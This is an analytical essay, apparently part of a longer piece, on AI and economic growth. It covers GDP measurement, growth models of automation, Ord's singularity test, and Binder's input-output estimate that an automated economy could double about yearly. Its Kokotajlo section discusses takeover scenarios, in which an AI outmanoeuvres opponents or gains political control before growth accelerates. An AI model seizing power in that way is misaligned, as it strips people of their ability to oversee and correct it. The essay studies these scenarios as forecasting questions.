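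A free service has no share of spending, so it adds nothing to share-weighted growth, however fast its use grows. Hulten and Nakamura (2020) conclude that the benefits of free online information are largely not counted in GDP. The GDP-B project tries to measure these benefits by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a service. Trammell thinks a perfect survey of this kind would solve the problem of pricing new products, but a slow-growing product could still pull down the average growth rate.

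GDP can also rise when production hardly changes. Ireland reported growth of 26% for 2015, largely because multinational companies had moved intellectual property there and the income from it became part of Irish GDP. Tebrake (2026), in *2025 SNA / BPM7*, lists mobile intellectual property among the problems that globalisation poses for national accounts, and quotes a Dublin economist who called the result "Alice in Wonderland economics". Growth that fast across the whole world would have met Cotra's definition of transformative AI. Moving a patent doesn't raise GWP, because it only shifts income from one country's GDP to another's, but it can distort the accounts of a small country. AI models and the rights to them are at least as easy to move as patents, so they could cause the same distortion.

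### Kokotajlo's case against using GDP to time AI progress

Even a perfect measure of GDP might be a poor guide to when AI becomes dangerous. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo wants to date AI progress by the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI could cause both this loss and faster growth, but the two may require different AI abilities and follow those abilities after different delays. Anyone who expects them to arrive together has to explain why the abilities and delays should match.

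Kokotajlo gives several reasons why the point of no return might come before the world economy accelerates. To accelerate the economy, AI has to do a large share of human work more cheaply than people can, and companies have to design products, build factories and displace established competitors. Gaining political power may require much less. A system that costs a million dollars a day to run would replace few workers, but it could guide a political faction. Governments might also keep their best systems off the market, which would keep growth low while military or political uses advance.

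His historical parallel is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but GWP growth didn't pick up strongly until around 1850. The parallel is weaker for the leading countries. British data, for example, would have given an observer more warning than GWP. Estimates from the Maddison Project, a historical database, imply that Britain's population grew by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, nearly three times the rate of the preceding five centuries.

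Kokotajlo also describes a takeoff that looks gradual in the growth figures, which do not signal the point of no return in advance. A government assembles enough computing power to build a human-level system that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The system soon outmanoeuvres its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. The takeoff is therefore slow by Christiano's test, even though the point of no return has already passed.

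He claims only that the point of no return is loosely connected to GDP, not that it must come first. The scenarios support that claim, but they don't show how likely each order of events is. They are also about when AI becomes dangerous, and don't settle how fast the economy will eventually grow.

One reply is that AI has many more ways to be useful than to seize power, so growth should accelerate somewhat before AI seizes power. Kokotajlo answers that by the time AI can do perhaps 30% of human tasks, enough to speed up growth, it may also be able to do the few needed to take control. His answer is weaker if AI products spread much faster than earlier technologies, because even limited systems would have time to raise output before stronger ones replaced them.

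### Alternatives to GDP

Kokotajlo agrees with another suggestion that the market value of leading AI companies would be a much better indicator than GWP. Investors pay for profits they expect years in the future, so valuations can rise before AI has much effect on output. Valuations can also rise because interest rates fall or investors are too optimistic.

Riedel suggests measuring physical changes directly, for example through energy use. A joule is the same in every year, so an energy series doesn't depend on a base year, the order in which products appear, or where companies book their profits. Physical limits on growth are also easier to express in energy than in dollars. Trammell recommends energy consumption for tracking how fast civilisation uses up the resources available to it, though not as a general replacement for GDP.

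Energy use is a poor measure of what people get from the energy, partly because it counts wasteful uses as much as valuable ones. It can also miss improvements. If engineers made every machine twice as efficient, output could double with no increase in energy use, and better software could transform research before anyone built another power station.

In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) propose measuring living standards using the extra pay that people demand for risking their lives at work. People have more to lose by dying as their lives improve, including through new products and free services. Preliminary estimates suggest that US lifetime wellbeing has risen five- to sevenfold since 1940, compared with about twofold by a standard method based on consumption. But the result is very sensitive to the interest rate used. Changing it by one percentage point changes estimated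 growth by one point a year, which multiplies or divides the total rise since 1940 by about 2.3.

None of these measures can replace GDP for every purpose, and measuring energy use doesn't answer Kokotajlo's objection. Power stations and factories take time to build, so total energy output might rise even later than GDP. Electricity use by AI data centres would probably rise earlier, since companies need power to train and run AI systems whether or not they sell them.

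## The view that growth keeps accelerating

Many growth models imply that the growth rate of an economy run by machines would keep rising, because investment can multiply machines in a way that it can't multiply workers. Better statistics wouldn't settle how fast such an economy would grow.

### Ideas and increasing returns

Economists often write output as

Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a)

Here A is the level of technology, K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labour and a is a number between 0 and 1. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both capital and labour doubles output. If we built a copy of every factory and staffed it with equally skilled workers, the new factories could use the same designs as the old ones. Economists call ideas "non-rival" because one factory can use a design without leaving less of it for another.

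If technology doubles as well, output quadruples. Doubling all three inputs therefore more than doubles output, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

Increasing returns make growth accelerate only if extra output leads to more of the inputs. Davidson calls an input "accumulable" if extra output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable because firms invest part of their output in new machines, and technology is accumulable because a richer economy can pay for more research. Labour isn't accumulable in today's rich countries, where people have had fewer children as incomes rose. With a fixed number of workers, extra capital eventually adds little because no workers are free to use the new machines.

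### The historical record

For most of history, labour could accumulate too, because more food allowed more people to survive. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined this with non-rival ideas. In the simplest version of such a model, land is fixed and output is A·P^a, where P is population. Population grows until income per person falls back to subsistence, so P^(1−a) is proportional to A. If each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, A grows at a rate proportional to P. Population therefore also grows at a rate proportional to P, so it follows a hyperbola with b = 1, like the curve von Foerster and his colleagues fitted in 1960.

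Equitable Growth summarises the population estimates that Kremer used. The growth rates below follow from them.

| Period | Population at start and end | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000–10,000 BC | 125,000 to 4 million | 0.00035% |
| 10,000–1000 BC | 4 million to 50 million | 0.028% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 million to 170 million | 0.12% |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 million to 265 million | 0.044% |
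| 1000–1500 | 265 million to 425 million | 0.094% |
| 1500–1750 | 425 million to 720 million | 0.21% |
| 1750–1850 | 720 million to 1.2 billion | 0.51% |
| 1850–1900 | 1.2 billion to 1.8 billion | 0.81% |
| 1900–1950 | 1.8 billion to 2.5 billion | 0.66% |

The growth rate rose about 1,900-fold between the first period and the last, and average population rose by about the same factor, assuming steady growth within each period. The two match only loosely in the periods between. The growth rate fell by more than half in the first millennium AD, even though there were more people than ever. The early figures are guesses.

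Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another. If more people produce more ideas, the societies that started with larger populations should have advanced faster. According to Davidson, five isolated regions ranked in the same order by technology in 1500 as by population in 10,000 BC. The probability of this happening by luck is 1 in 120, but population isn't the only possible explanation. Eurasia, for instance, may have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia.

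David Roodman fitted a hyperbola to GWP since 10,000 BC, and the curve reaches infinity by 2047. With his estimate of b = 0.5 and T = 2047, the formula g = 1/(b(T − t)) gives growth of 0.028% a year in 5000 BC and 0.31% in 1400. In Roodman's data, growth first passed 0.03% and 0.3% at about those dates, so the formula matches them closely. The match is much worse for the last 120 years. The formula gives 1.4% for 1900, when growth was about to pass 3%, and 7.1% for 2019, more than twice the actual rate.

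Roodman also built a version with random shocks. Its median date for the first year of explosive growth is 2043, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065. Davidson doesn't accept these dates as a forecast because the model assumes that more output still produces more people.

### Why growth stopped accelerating, and how AI could restart it

Birth rates in the leading economies began to fall around 1880, even as incomes rose. On Davidson's account, this broke the loop in which new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people produced more ideas. Since then, growth in income per person has depended on a growing number of researchers, who have roughly offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. If AI systems could do everything that workers do, the economy could again turn output into labour, this time by building machines. This would restore the loop, and growth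 should accelerate as it did before.

This account could be wrong about the past. Many economic historians think that growth jumped once, around the Industrial Revolution, instead of climbing smoothly for millennia. Growth around that time was faster than Roodman's own model predicts, which gives them some support. Alternatively, the acceleration may have ended because ideas became harder to find, in which case adding workers, human or artificial, would help less. Davidson doubts this explanation. In several growth models he examined, growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if population had kept responding to output, even with ideas getting harder to find as fast as they did.

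Models built to explain the steady growth of the twentieth century also tend to produce explosive growth once machines can replace workers, so the case that AI would accelerate growth doesn't depend entirely on ancient history. How fast growth becomes, and whether it keeps accelerating, depends on which work the machines take over.

### Automating production alone

Trammell and Korinek start with machines that are perfect substitutes for workers in production:

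Y = A·K + B·L

B is the output of one worker and A is the output of one machine. If output consists of machines, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. As machines multiply, the human term becomes negligible. If the economy reinvests a share s of its output, and machines wear out slowly, it grows at a rate of

g = s·A

With fixed technology, this rate is constant. It may be very high, but the economy grows exponentially and has no singularity.

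Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how high it could be. In their version, technology stands still and the economy invests in both ordinary capital and AI workers. Growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI system that does one person's job costs no more than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

They put the human brain's computing power at 10^15 operations per second. Matching it cost about $15,000 at the hardware prices of the time, so a saving rate of 20% would be enough, and Western countries have saved that much in the past. But if the brain needs ten times as much computing, the cost is $150,000, and even an economy that saved everything would only just reach 30% growth. The estimate also leaves out robot bodies, and an industrial welding robot cost around $100,000.

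The formula implies that growth is proportional to s divided by the cost to the power 0.7, so a tenfold fall in cost makes growth five times faster. Erdil and Besiroglu report that the price of computing was halving about every two and a half years. If that continued and computing remained the main cost, the model's growth rate would double roughly every three and a half years.

Steady improvement in machines has a similar effect. In the equation g = s·A, if A rises by a constant percentage each year, so does the growth rate. Trammell and Korinek imagine robots that double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second.

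The acceleration can also be so slow that it hardly matters. Suppose growth starts at 30% a year (g = 0.26) and technology improves by 2% a year. The growth rate then takes 35 years to double, by which time output has grown more than 400,000-fold. The acceleration would therefore become obvious only if the economy could physically grow that much.

A small dependence on land removes even this acceleration. If land and other natural resources have a fixed 5% share of output, and machines have the other 95%, growth settles at 20 times the rate of technological progress. Before automation, when capital's share is about a third, growth is 1.5 times that rate. So if technology improves by 1% a year, automation raises growth from 1.5% to a steady 20% a year.

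Even a one-off gain can produce explosive growth if it comes quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy in which machines take over 90% of tasks and people concentrate on the remaining 10%. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, output could rise 100-fold. This figure assumes practically unlimited machine input for the automated tasks, which they concede is generous. If the rise took ten years, growth would average 58% a year, and if it took more than about 17 years, growth would average less than 30%. In this case growth does peak, at a rate that depends on how quickly automation spreads.

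### Automating research as well

For the growth rate to rise by itself, output has to feed back into technology. Suppose machines do all the work, in factories and in laboratories. The economy then has three equations:

Y = A·K^d

dK/dt = s·Y

(dA/dt)/A = c·Y^λ / A^φ

K now includes the machines that have replaced workers. The exponent d is 1 if doubling the machines doubles output, and less than 1 if land or something else in fixed supply limits output. In the third equation, research effort is a constant share of output. The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and is below 1 if research teams duplicate one another's work, while φ measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

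Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth is hyperbolic if

λ/φ + d > 1

A shortcut in Trammell and Korinek shows where the condition comes from. Suppose d is below 1 and capital stays proportional to output. The first equation then makes output proportional to A^(1/(1−d)). Putting this into the third equation, technology grows at a rate proportional to

A^(λ/(1−d) − φ)

If the exponent is positive, better technology speeds up further technological progress, and the growth rate rises without limit. If the exponent is negative, ideas become harder to find faster than the economy can add research effort, and growth slows. The growth rate stays constant only if the exponent is exactly zero, so steady exponential growth would be a coincidence in these equations.

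Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated λ/φ for the US economy at about 0.32. Growth is then hyperbolic if d is above 0.68. A 5% share for land corresponds to d = 0.95, so the condition holds easily. Automating research therefore restores the acceleration that land removed when machines worked only in production.

The equations can be solved in a simple case. Let λ = 1, φ = 3 and d = 1, and let u be the time left before the singularity. Then

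A is proportional to 1/u, K to 1/u³ and Y to 1/u⁴

Output is A times K, as the first equation requires. The second equation holds because capital rises at a speed proportional to 1/u⁴. Technology grows at a rate of 1/u, as the third equation gives when Y is divided by A³. So b is 1/4 and output grows at 4/u. Growth passes 30% a year 15 years before the singularity and 100% a year just under six years before it. The feedback is weaker than in Roodman's fit, and each doubling takes 84% as long as the one before.

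Partial automation may be enough for growth to keep accelerating. Aghion, Jones and Jones derived a condition for an economy in which people still do part of the work and capital can replace labour moderately well (an elasticity of substitution of 1). Suppose capital has the same share, x, in production and research. With λ = 1 and φ = 3, growth is hyperbolic if x/(1 − x) is greater than 3, which means x is greater than three quarters. They also show that the result is much less favourable to hyperbolic growth if the remaining human tasks are harder to replace.

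The condition for accelerating growth is much stricter if machines do the research but production still depends on workers. Research effort then rises only in proportion to technology, so λ has to exceed φ. With λ/φ at about a third, technology growth eventually slows toward zero unless population grows. If population grows by 1% a year, automating research raises the long-run growth of technology only from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

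But that estimate of λ/φ may be too low for AI. Trammell and Korinek discuss an estimate that rises to about 0.6 after adjusting for the fall in researchers' average ability as more people enter the profession. AI laboratories could avoid that fall by running copies of their best system. For semiconductors, λ/φ is about 5 if the industry gained nothing from research elsewhere, and for AI software it also seems to be above 1. A singularity is therefore easier to reach in software than in the whole economy.

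Automated research could also cause a long burst of growth, even if the burst eventually faded. With software as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers worldwide. That capacity had been doubling about every ten months. The burst might last long enough for researchers to work out how to automate production, and then the more favourable condition would apply.

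Experiments may have to be done one after another, however, in which case adding researchers can only raise the growth rate of technology towards some maximum. This would rule out hyperbolic growth. But it wouldn't cap the growth rate of output if production were fully automated and land weren't a constraint, because output growth, g = s·A, would keep rising with A.

### Ord's test for a singularity

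All these hyperbolas come from equations in which growth is a power of the level reached. Ord asks what happens under other equations. His subject is AI that improves AI, so in his paper A stands for the capability of AI systems and not for the technology of the whole economy. The general equation is

dA/dt = f(A)

where f can be any function that stays positive. A small rise in capability, dA, takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A0 gives the time needed to reach infinity:

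T = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A0 to infinity

If the integral is finite, capability has a singularity at T; otherwise, capability is finite on every date. For f(A) = A², the integral is 1/A0, which is finite. For f(A) = A, the integral grows like log A and diverges, as expected, because exponential growth has no singularity.

The interesting case lies between these two:

dA/dt = A·log A

The growth rate is log A, which rises without limit as A rises, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But the integral of 1/(A·log A) is log(log A), which also goes to infinity, though very slowly, so A never becomes infinite in finite time. If time is in years and A starts at 2.718, where log(log A) is zero, A has a billion digits after less than 22 years. The solution is an exponential of an exponential, the same shape as in Nordhaus's simulation.

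| f(A) | Path of A | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Exponential | No |
| A·log A | Exponential of an exponential | No |
| A·(log A)² | Like e^(1/(T − t)) | Yes |
| A² | Like 1/(T − t) | Yes |
| e^A | Like −log(T − t) | Yes |

The A·log A equation could arise if A counts AI researchers and each one's productivity rises slightly as their number grows, in proportion to log A. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred this form because it avoids infinity. Ord considers it plausible but narrow, since the result would change if researchers duplicated a little work or ideas became slightly harder to find.

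Growth figures also can't be used to tell whether a singularity lies ahead, because the integral in the test depends on f at arbitrarily high levels of output, where nobody can measure it. Suppose two economies both start at Y = 1 with growth of 3% a year. In the first, the growth rate is 0.03·Y^0.25, which gives a singularity after 133 years. In the second, it is 0.03·(1 + 0.25·log Y), which never gives one. Output doubles in about 21 years in both, and by then growth is 3.57% in the first and 3.52% in the second, a difference smaller than routine revisions to GDP.

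### Why a singularity needs ever-shorter generations

Differential equations treat feedback as continuous, so every improvement immediately speeds up the next. In practice, AI developers have to design, train and test a system before it can help to build its successor. Ord therefore counts rounds of the loop. Let A_n be capability after n rounds, and let τ_n be the generation time of round n. Capability has a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

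- The sum τ_1 + τ_2 + τ_3 + … is finite.
- A_n eventually exceeds every finite level.

If the sum is infinite, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability is finite on that date. If A_n stays below some level, capability can't go to infinity however many rounds there are. But if the sum is finite and A_n grows without bound, infinitely many rounds finish by a finite date, and capability passes every level before then.

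The sum is finite only if the generation time approaches zero quickly enough. It is infinite if round n takes 1/n years, but one year if round n takes 1/2^n years. Any minimum generation time above zero rules out a singularity. With a minimum of one week, for example, at most 52 rounds fit into a year.

The size of each improvement hardly affects whether there is a singularity, as two of Ord's examples show. In the first, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A rises to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits in just over two years, but the process never reaches a singularity. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. The first four rounds again take about two years and raise A from 1 to only 3.1, yet this process reaches a singularity about a century after it starts. We can therefore infer very little from a singularity about how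 fast growth will be at any earlier time.

Doubling time depends on both the generation time and the gain per round. If every round takes six months but the gains keep growing without limit, the doubling time shrinks towards zero. Growth then accelerates indefinitely without a singularity. A minimum generation time therefore creates a maximum growth rate only if the gain per round is also limited.

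### What happens when generation time stops shrinking

Some feedback loops in AI already take only seconds, such as when an AI system rewrites the software around it. Developing better methods for training a new model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Ord expects the fast loops to run out of improvements unless the slow ones also advance, and he doubts that anyone can cut the time the slow ones take to nearly zero.

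He finds it plausible that each round would improve capability by a constant percentage. In that case, an intelligence explosion would go through several phases. At first, human researchers set the pace and capability grows exponentially. As AI takes over more of the research, rounds become shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once rounds can't get any shorter, capability grows exponentially again, but much faster than in the first phase. Finally, it approaches some upper limit and growth falls towards zero.

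The third phase is the plateau described earlier, where the shortest possible round and the gain per round set the maximum growth rate. A hyperbola fitted to the second phase wouldn't reveal that maximum.

This would be the maximum for AI capability. GWP growth could peak at a different rate and time, because its feedback loop also includes building factories, power stations and robots, which takes time.

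### How far the models are meant to apply

The researchers who develop these models take a prediction of infinite output as a sign of where the equations fail, as in Ord's comparison with physics. Davidson likewise argues that a model can be informative until physical limits apply, and he expects growth to slow eventually. In Trammell and Korinek's framework, growth can accelerate for a substantial period while natural resources have a small share of output, then slow once that share becomes large enough.

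Their claim that growth has no ceiling therefore applies only within the range where their equations hold, and growth could still peak beyond it. In practice, they disagree with sceptics about whether that range extends past 30% growth a year. Davidson gives more than a one-in-three chance of explosive growth if AI can do everything that workers do, and more than a 10% chance for this century overall. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance at about 50% if AI can do most or all tasks, and consider any estimate below 20% unreasonable. By contrast, all the economists in a survey that Davidson cites thought it at least 90% likely that growth in income per person would average below 5% a year to 2100, although the survey didn't ask them to consider advanced AI.

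Erdil and Besiroglu also try to estimate where an unknown bottleneck might stop the acceleration. Growth has risen about 30-fold since the early agricultural era, and one major bottleneck, population, has appeared in that time. A simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance that another appears before growth rises another tenfold. The same rule gives a 50% chance of a new bottleneck by the time growth has risen another 30-fold or so, to roughly 0.95 per year, when output would double about every nine months. These estimates are extremely rough because they rest on a single past bottleneck. After looking at land, energy and capital individually, Erdil and Besiroglu think 40% is too high.

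## The view that growth settles at the speed at which machines can reproduce

In an economy without workers, growth depends on how quickly machines can make more machines. In the simplest case, where one kind of machine builds copies of itself and technology doesn't improve, Trammell and Korinek's equation g = s·A gives a constant rate. But real machines also need steel, electricity and buildings, which other machines have to produce. Calculating the rate therefore requires data on the whole economy.

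### A two-sector example

Suppose an economy has one kind of machine, which can either make steel or build machines. A machine at the steelworks makes 4 tonnes of steel a year. A machine at the factory builds one new machine a year, using 2 tonnes of steel. So it takes 1.5 machines to produce one machine a year: one at the factory and half of one at the steelworks. If nothing wears out and all output goes into expansion, the number of machines grows at

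g = 1/1.5 = 0.67 per year

Over a full year, that is growth of 95%.

The economy grows this fast only if a third of its machines make steel. If 50 out of 100 machines make steel, the other 50 can build only 50 new machines a year, and unused steel piles up. If only 20 make steel, there is enough steel for just 40 new machines. Economies with many products also have a best mix, which gives the fastest steady growth. Economists call this fastest rate the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to compute it.

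The reciprocal of g is the time the machines take to build an equal number of new machines, here 1.5 years. Factory work accounts for one year and steelmaking for half a year. If steelmaking needed ten times as many machines, the total would be six years and g would fall to 0.17, while if it needed none, g would rise only to 1. The more capital a sector ties up, therefore, the more it limits growth. Wear also lowers g, from 0.67 to 0.57 if a tenth of the machines wear out each year.

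### The calculation for the US economy

Binder's estimate that an automated economy could double roughly every year comes from the same calculation with 398 sectors. He sets it out in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a technical series that uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity used to make aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and, according to Binder, used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, coming within a couple of percentage points.

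The calculation begins with a material balance, which says that each sector's output must equal the sum of its uses:

x = Ux + Wx + B·(dx/dt) + c

Here x lists every sector's output in dollars per year. Ux covers goods that industries use up, such as the steel in a car, and Wx covers replacements for worn-out equipment. B gives the amount of each kind of capital an industry needs per dollar of yearly output, so B·(dx/dt) is the capital needed for expansion. Household consumption is c. The model has no foreign trade.

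Growth is fastest when c is zero and every sector grows at the same rate g. Then dx/dt = gx, and the balance becomes

x − Ux − Wx = g·Bx

All output left after replacing used-up and worn-out goods becomes new capital. Solving the equation gives the growth rate and the mix of sectors that sustains it.

The mix of output is very different from today's. Machinery rises from 1.1% of US output to 17.1%, construction from 4.7% to 19.5%, and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Making robots accounts for only 1.4% of output and running data centres for 0.5%.

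Binder measures physical output and doesn't try to convert it into GDP, because automation would drastically change the prices that GDP depends on. On the steady path, however, the choice of prices doesn't affect measured growth. If the quantity of every product grows by 80%, real output grows by 80% at old prices, new prices or any average of the two. The index problems return while the mix of sectors is changing or when new products appear.

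### What robots, mines and delays do to the rate

The growth rate depends heavily on how many hours plants run. With free labour and today's working hours, it is 0.61 per year. It rises to 0.85 at "emergency utilisation", where plants run around the clock as in wartime but still stop for maintenance, and to 1.38 if they never stop. Binder expects a robot economy to operate somewhere between the last two.

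The table adds one cost at a time. All rows except the last assume that the economy reinvests all its output.

| Costs included | g at emergency utilisation | Growth over one year | g if plants never stop | Growth over one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 134% | 1.38 | 297% |
| Robots and computing added | 0.79 | 120% | 1.26 | 253% |
| Costlier mining and energy added | 0.70 | 101% | 1.20 | 232% |
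| Delays added | 0.59 | 80% | 0.95 | 159% |
| Consumption added | 0.32 | 38% | 0.57 | 77% |

Robots and computing reduce growth only slightly because Binder assumes they are cheap. A robot body costs $30,000 and, working almost nonstop, replaces about four full-time workers. A server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre. If matching a brain takes 10^15 operations per second, one server can do the thinking for about 130 workers.

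If robots cost ten times as much and computing needs are ten times as large, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, and the doubling time lengthens from ten and a half months to a year and a half. Binder, though, says that a tenfold rise in these costs wouldn't affect growth significantly.

The third row shows the rate if mining and fossil fuel extraction require twice as much capital. Most of the effect comes from oil and gas. Doubling the capital needed to mine copper, nickel, lead and zinc lowers the rate by only 0.002.

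This row is also meant to allow for a switch away from fossil fuels, but it looks optimistic. Binder's detailed model of an all-electric economy, which uses costs projected for 2030, gives a rate of 0.45 for solar power with four hours of battery storage and 0.50 for nuclear power. Both are well below 0.70, even before construction delays. A purely solar grid with four hours of storage also couldn't supply power through a winter night. An economy that gave up fossil fuels early would probably take closer to two years than one to double, as Binder acknowledges.

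The US isn't an unusually favourable case. A coarser version of the calculation, with free labour and ordinary working hours, gives 0.54 for the US, 0.39 for Germany and 0.68 for France. Ireland reaches 1.14, but only because multinational companies book profits there, which inflates its output relative to its factories.

### Why delays matter more as growth gets faster

A new factory produces nothing until builders finish it. Suppose each unit of capital makes k units of new capital a year, and each new unit takes a time L to come into use. The capital entering service today is then what the economy produced a time L ago:

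dK/dt = k·K(t − L)

If capital grows steadily, K is proportional to e^(gt). Putting this into the equation and dividing both sides by e^(gt) gives

g = k·e^(−gL)

The growth rate appears on both sides of the equation because the economy keeps growing during the delay. If the delay is half a year, faster growth means that the capital stock half a year ago was a smaller fraction of today's. The equation then gives the following rates.

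| k (per year) | g without a delay | g with a half-year delay | Doubling time with the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 12 months |
| 10 | 10 | 2.7 | 3 months |
| 100 | 100 | 5.7 | 6 weeks |

Making the machines a hundred times as productive makes growth only about eight times faster. Halving the delay to three months raises growth from 0.70 to 0.82 at k = 1. At k = 100, it raises growth from 5.7 to 9.4, about as much as making the machines another ten times as productive.

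Like Ord's minimum generation time, a fixed delay doesn't by itself cap the growth rate. The rate keeps rising with the logarithm of k, so it would have no maximum if machines improved without limit.

At the rates in Binder's table, delays slow growth moderately. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years. The average wait is about half the construction time because builders install materials gradually. The table assumes average waits of six months for structures and one month for equipment, so it corresponds to factories that take about a year to build. In a separate test without the extra mining costs or any equipment delay, Binder finds that a two-year average wait for structures lowers the rate from 0.79 to 0.49.

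### How much output people would reinvest

The von Neumann rate assumes that people consume nothing beyond what production itself uses up. To allow for consumption, Binder uses a standard model named after the economist Frank Ramsey, in which a planner weighs consumption now against more consumption later:

g = (r − ρ)/η

Here r is the von Neumann rate, which is also the return on reinvested output. The discount rate ρ measures how much less people value the future simply because it comes later or may never arrive. The number η measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

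Binder's results closely fit ρ = 0.1 and η = 1.5. For example, if plants never stop, g = (0.95 − 0.1)/1.5 = 0.57. At emergency utilisation, g is 0.32, so output doubles in about 26 months. The maximum possible rate in that case is 0.59, so growing at 0.32 means reinvesting about 54% of the output left after replacing worn-out capital. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest only replaces worn-out capital.

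Whether growth passes 30% a year can depend on η, and estimates of η range from about 1 to 2. With r = 0.59 and ρ = 0.1, growth is 63% a year if η = 1 and 28% if η = 2. A higher discount rate ρ also lowers growth, and people might discount the future heavily if they thought advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

In a simpler example from Binder, the economy reinvests half its output and doubles every 20 months. With full reinvestment, it would grow at a rate of about 0.83 per year, near the top of the table. If the full-reinvestment rate were instead 0.59, which accounts for delays and costlier mining, reinvesting half would double output every 28 months.

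Competition between countries could push saving up. Suppose two countries start at the same size and each can grow at a rate of 0.8 per year if it reinvests everything. If one does so and the other reinvests only half, the first is more than twice as large after two years. A government that feared its rival might therefore save far more than its citizens would prefer.

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998) that when technology offers few good investments, improving it mainly makes people save more. Once technology creates a very high demand for investment, saving responds much less to further demand, and better technology can raise the rate of return instead. Growth rates can then be very high in principle.

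### How long the first doubling would take

Today's economy couldn't grow at the von Neumann rate on the first day of full automation, because it produces too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery. Binder models the transition with a simplified, 71-sector version of the tables. In the model, a planner moves the economy towards the fastest-growing mix while keeping consumption in every sector at or above today's level.

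Machinery and metals double within months because the economy makes so little of them now. Energy takes the longest to double among the sectors that matter most for growth, because it is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of capital. Since every industry needs energy, Binder uses energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size.

The table shows his results at emergency utilisation. The saving rate is the largest share of GDP that the economy can invest.

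| Saving and construction delay | First doubling of energy output | Next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption frozen, everything else reinvested, no delay | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| 50% saving, half-year delay | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 30% saving, half-year delay | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 30% saving, one-year delay | 6.7 years | more than 3.3 years |

With plausible delays and saving, the first doubling usually takes four to five years. In the second row, energy output grows by an average of 17% a year during the first doubling and 35% during the next. An observer who knew only the first figure would underestimate the eventual growth rate, even though the machines themselves never improve.

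Saving more than about 70% of GDP doesn't speed up the transition, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. Tearing down existing buildings for their materials saves a few months at most. Most of them are in use, and much of the rest is housing, which is poorly suited to use as factories.

The growth rate affects how soon the economy doubles much more than the amount of early investment does. Binder illustrates this with a separate automated sector that reinvests all its output and receives a share of GDP each year. If the sector receives 13% of GDP, roughly what the US now invests in physical capital, the economy doubles in about five years, compared with about twelve if it receives 0.1%.

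The transition model starts with mature automation in an otherwise unchanged economy. In practice, investors would take time to shift their money and builders would have to learn to work with robots, which would add to the delay. But companies might build many robots and chip factories before the last human job disappeared, which would shorten it.

### Estimates from other methods

Binder cites Hanson's 2001 model of growth with machine intelligence among the estimates that agree with his own. Hanson models the economy as a whole instead of following steel and electricity through hundreds of industries. In his model, computers take over more jobs as they become cheaper, and the growth rate rises tenfold or more. A tenfold rise from 3% gives about 30% a year, at which the economy doubles in a little over two and a half years. The two results therefore agree on the general scale of growth but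 not on a precise doubling time.

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) tentatively estimate that, with today's physical technology and plentiful AI labour, the doubling time for robots would be on the order of a year. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, but people built those robots, and companies bought them for a limited range of jobs.

Based on the supply chains for robot parts, Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that manufacturers could produce 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surges. It also found that output of established kinds of robot has doubled every 10 to 16 months. This corresponds to a growth rate of 0.52 to 0.83 per year, a range that includes Binder's 0.59. In his transition model, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

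The match with Epoch's figures is better evidence for the early increase in robot production than for the long-run growth rate. A small industry can grow quickly by drawing steel, power and chips away from the rest of the economy, as smartphone makers once did, but the economy as a whole has nowhere else to draw them from.

### Chip-making as a bottleneck

One objection to Binder's figures is that advanced chips are much harder to make than ordinary machinery. The machines that print them have long supply chains, and doubling production of these chips every year could be difficult even with unlimited money.

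In a forum reply posted as djbinder, Binder distinguishes between growth starting from today's economy and growth in an economy already arranged to expand as fast as possible. He doesn't see how chips could be the bottleneck in the second case, because they make up a small share of the capital needed. An industry with long lead times can start from a larger base, so that enough of its products arrive each year. He is also sceptical that chips would hold back the transition to such an economy, but he concedes that he hasn't studied the question in detail and that his broad sectors could hide a bottleneck.

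His reply depends on AI needing about as much computing power as the human brain. The two-sector example gives a way to check how much this matters, because each cost adds to the reciprocal of g. With free labour, the reciprocal is 1/0.85, or 1.18 years. Robots and computing add about 0.09 years, raising it to 1.27 years. If they were ten times as expensive, they should add 0.9 years instead, giving a rate of about 0.48, close to the 0.46 in Binder's model. If they were a hundred times as expensive, growth would be about 10% a year.

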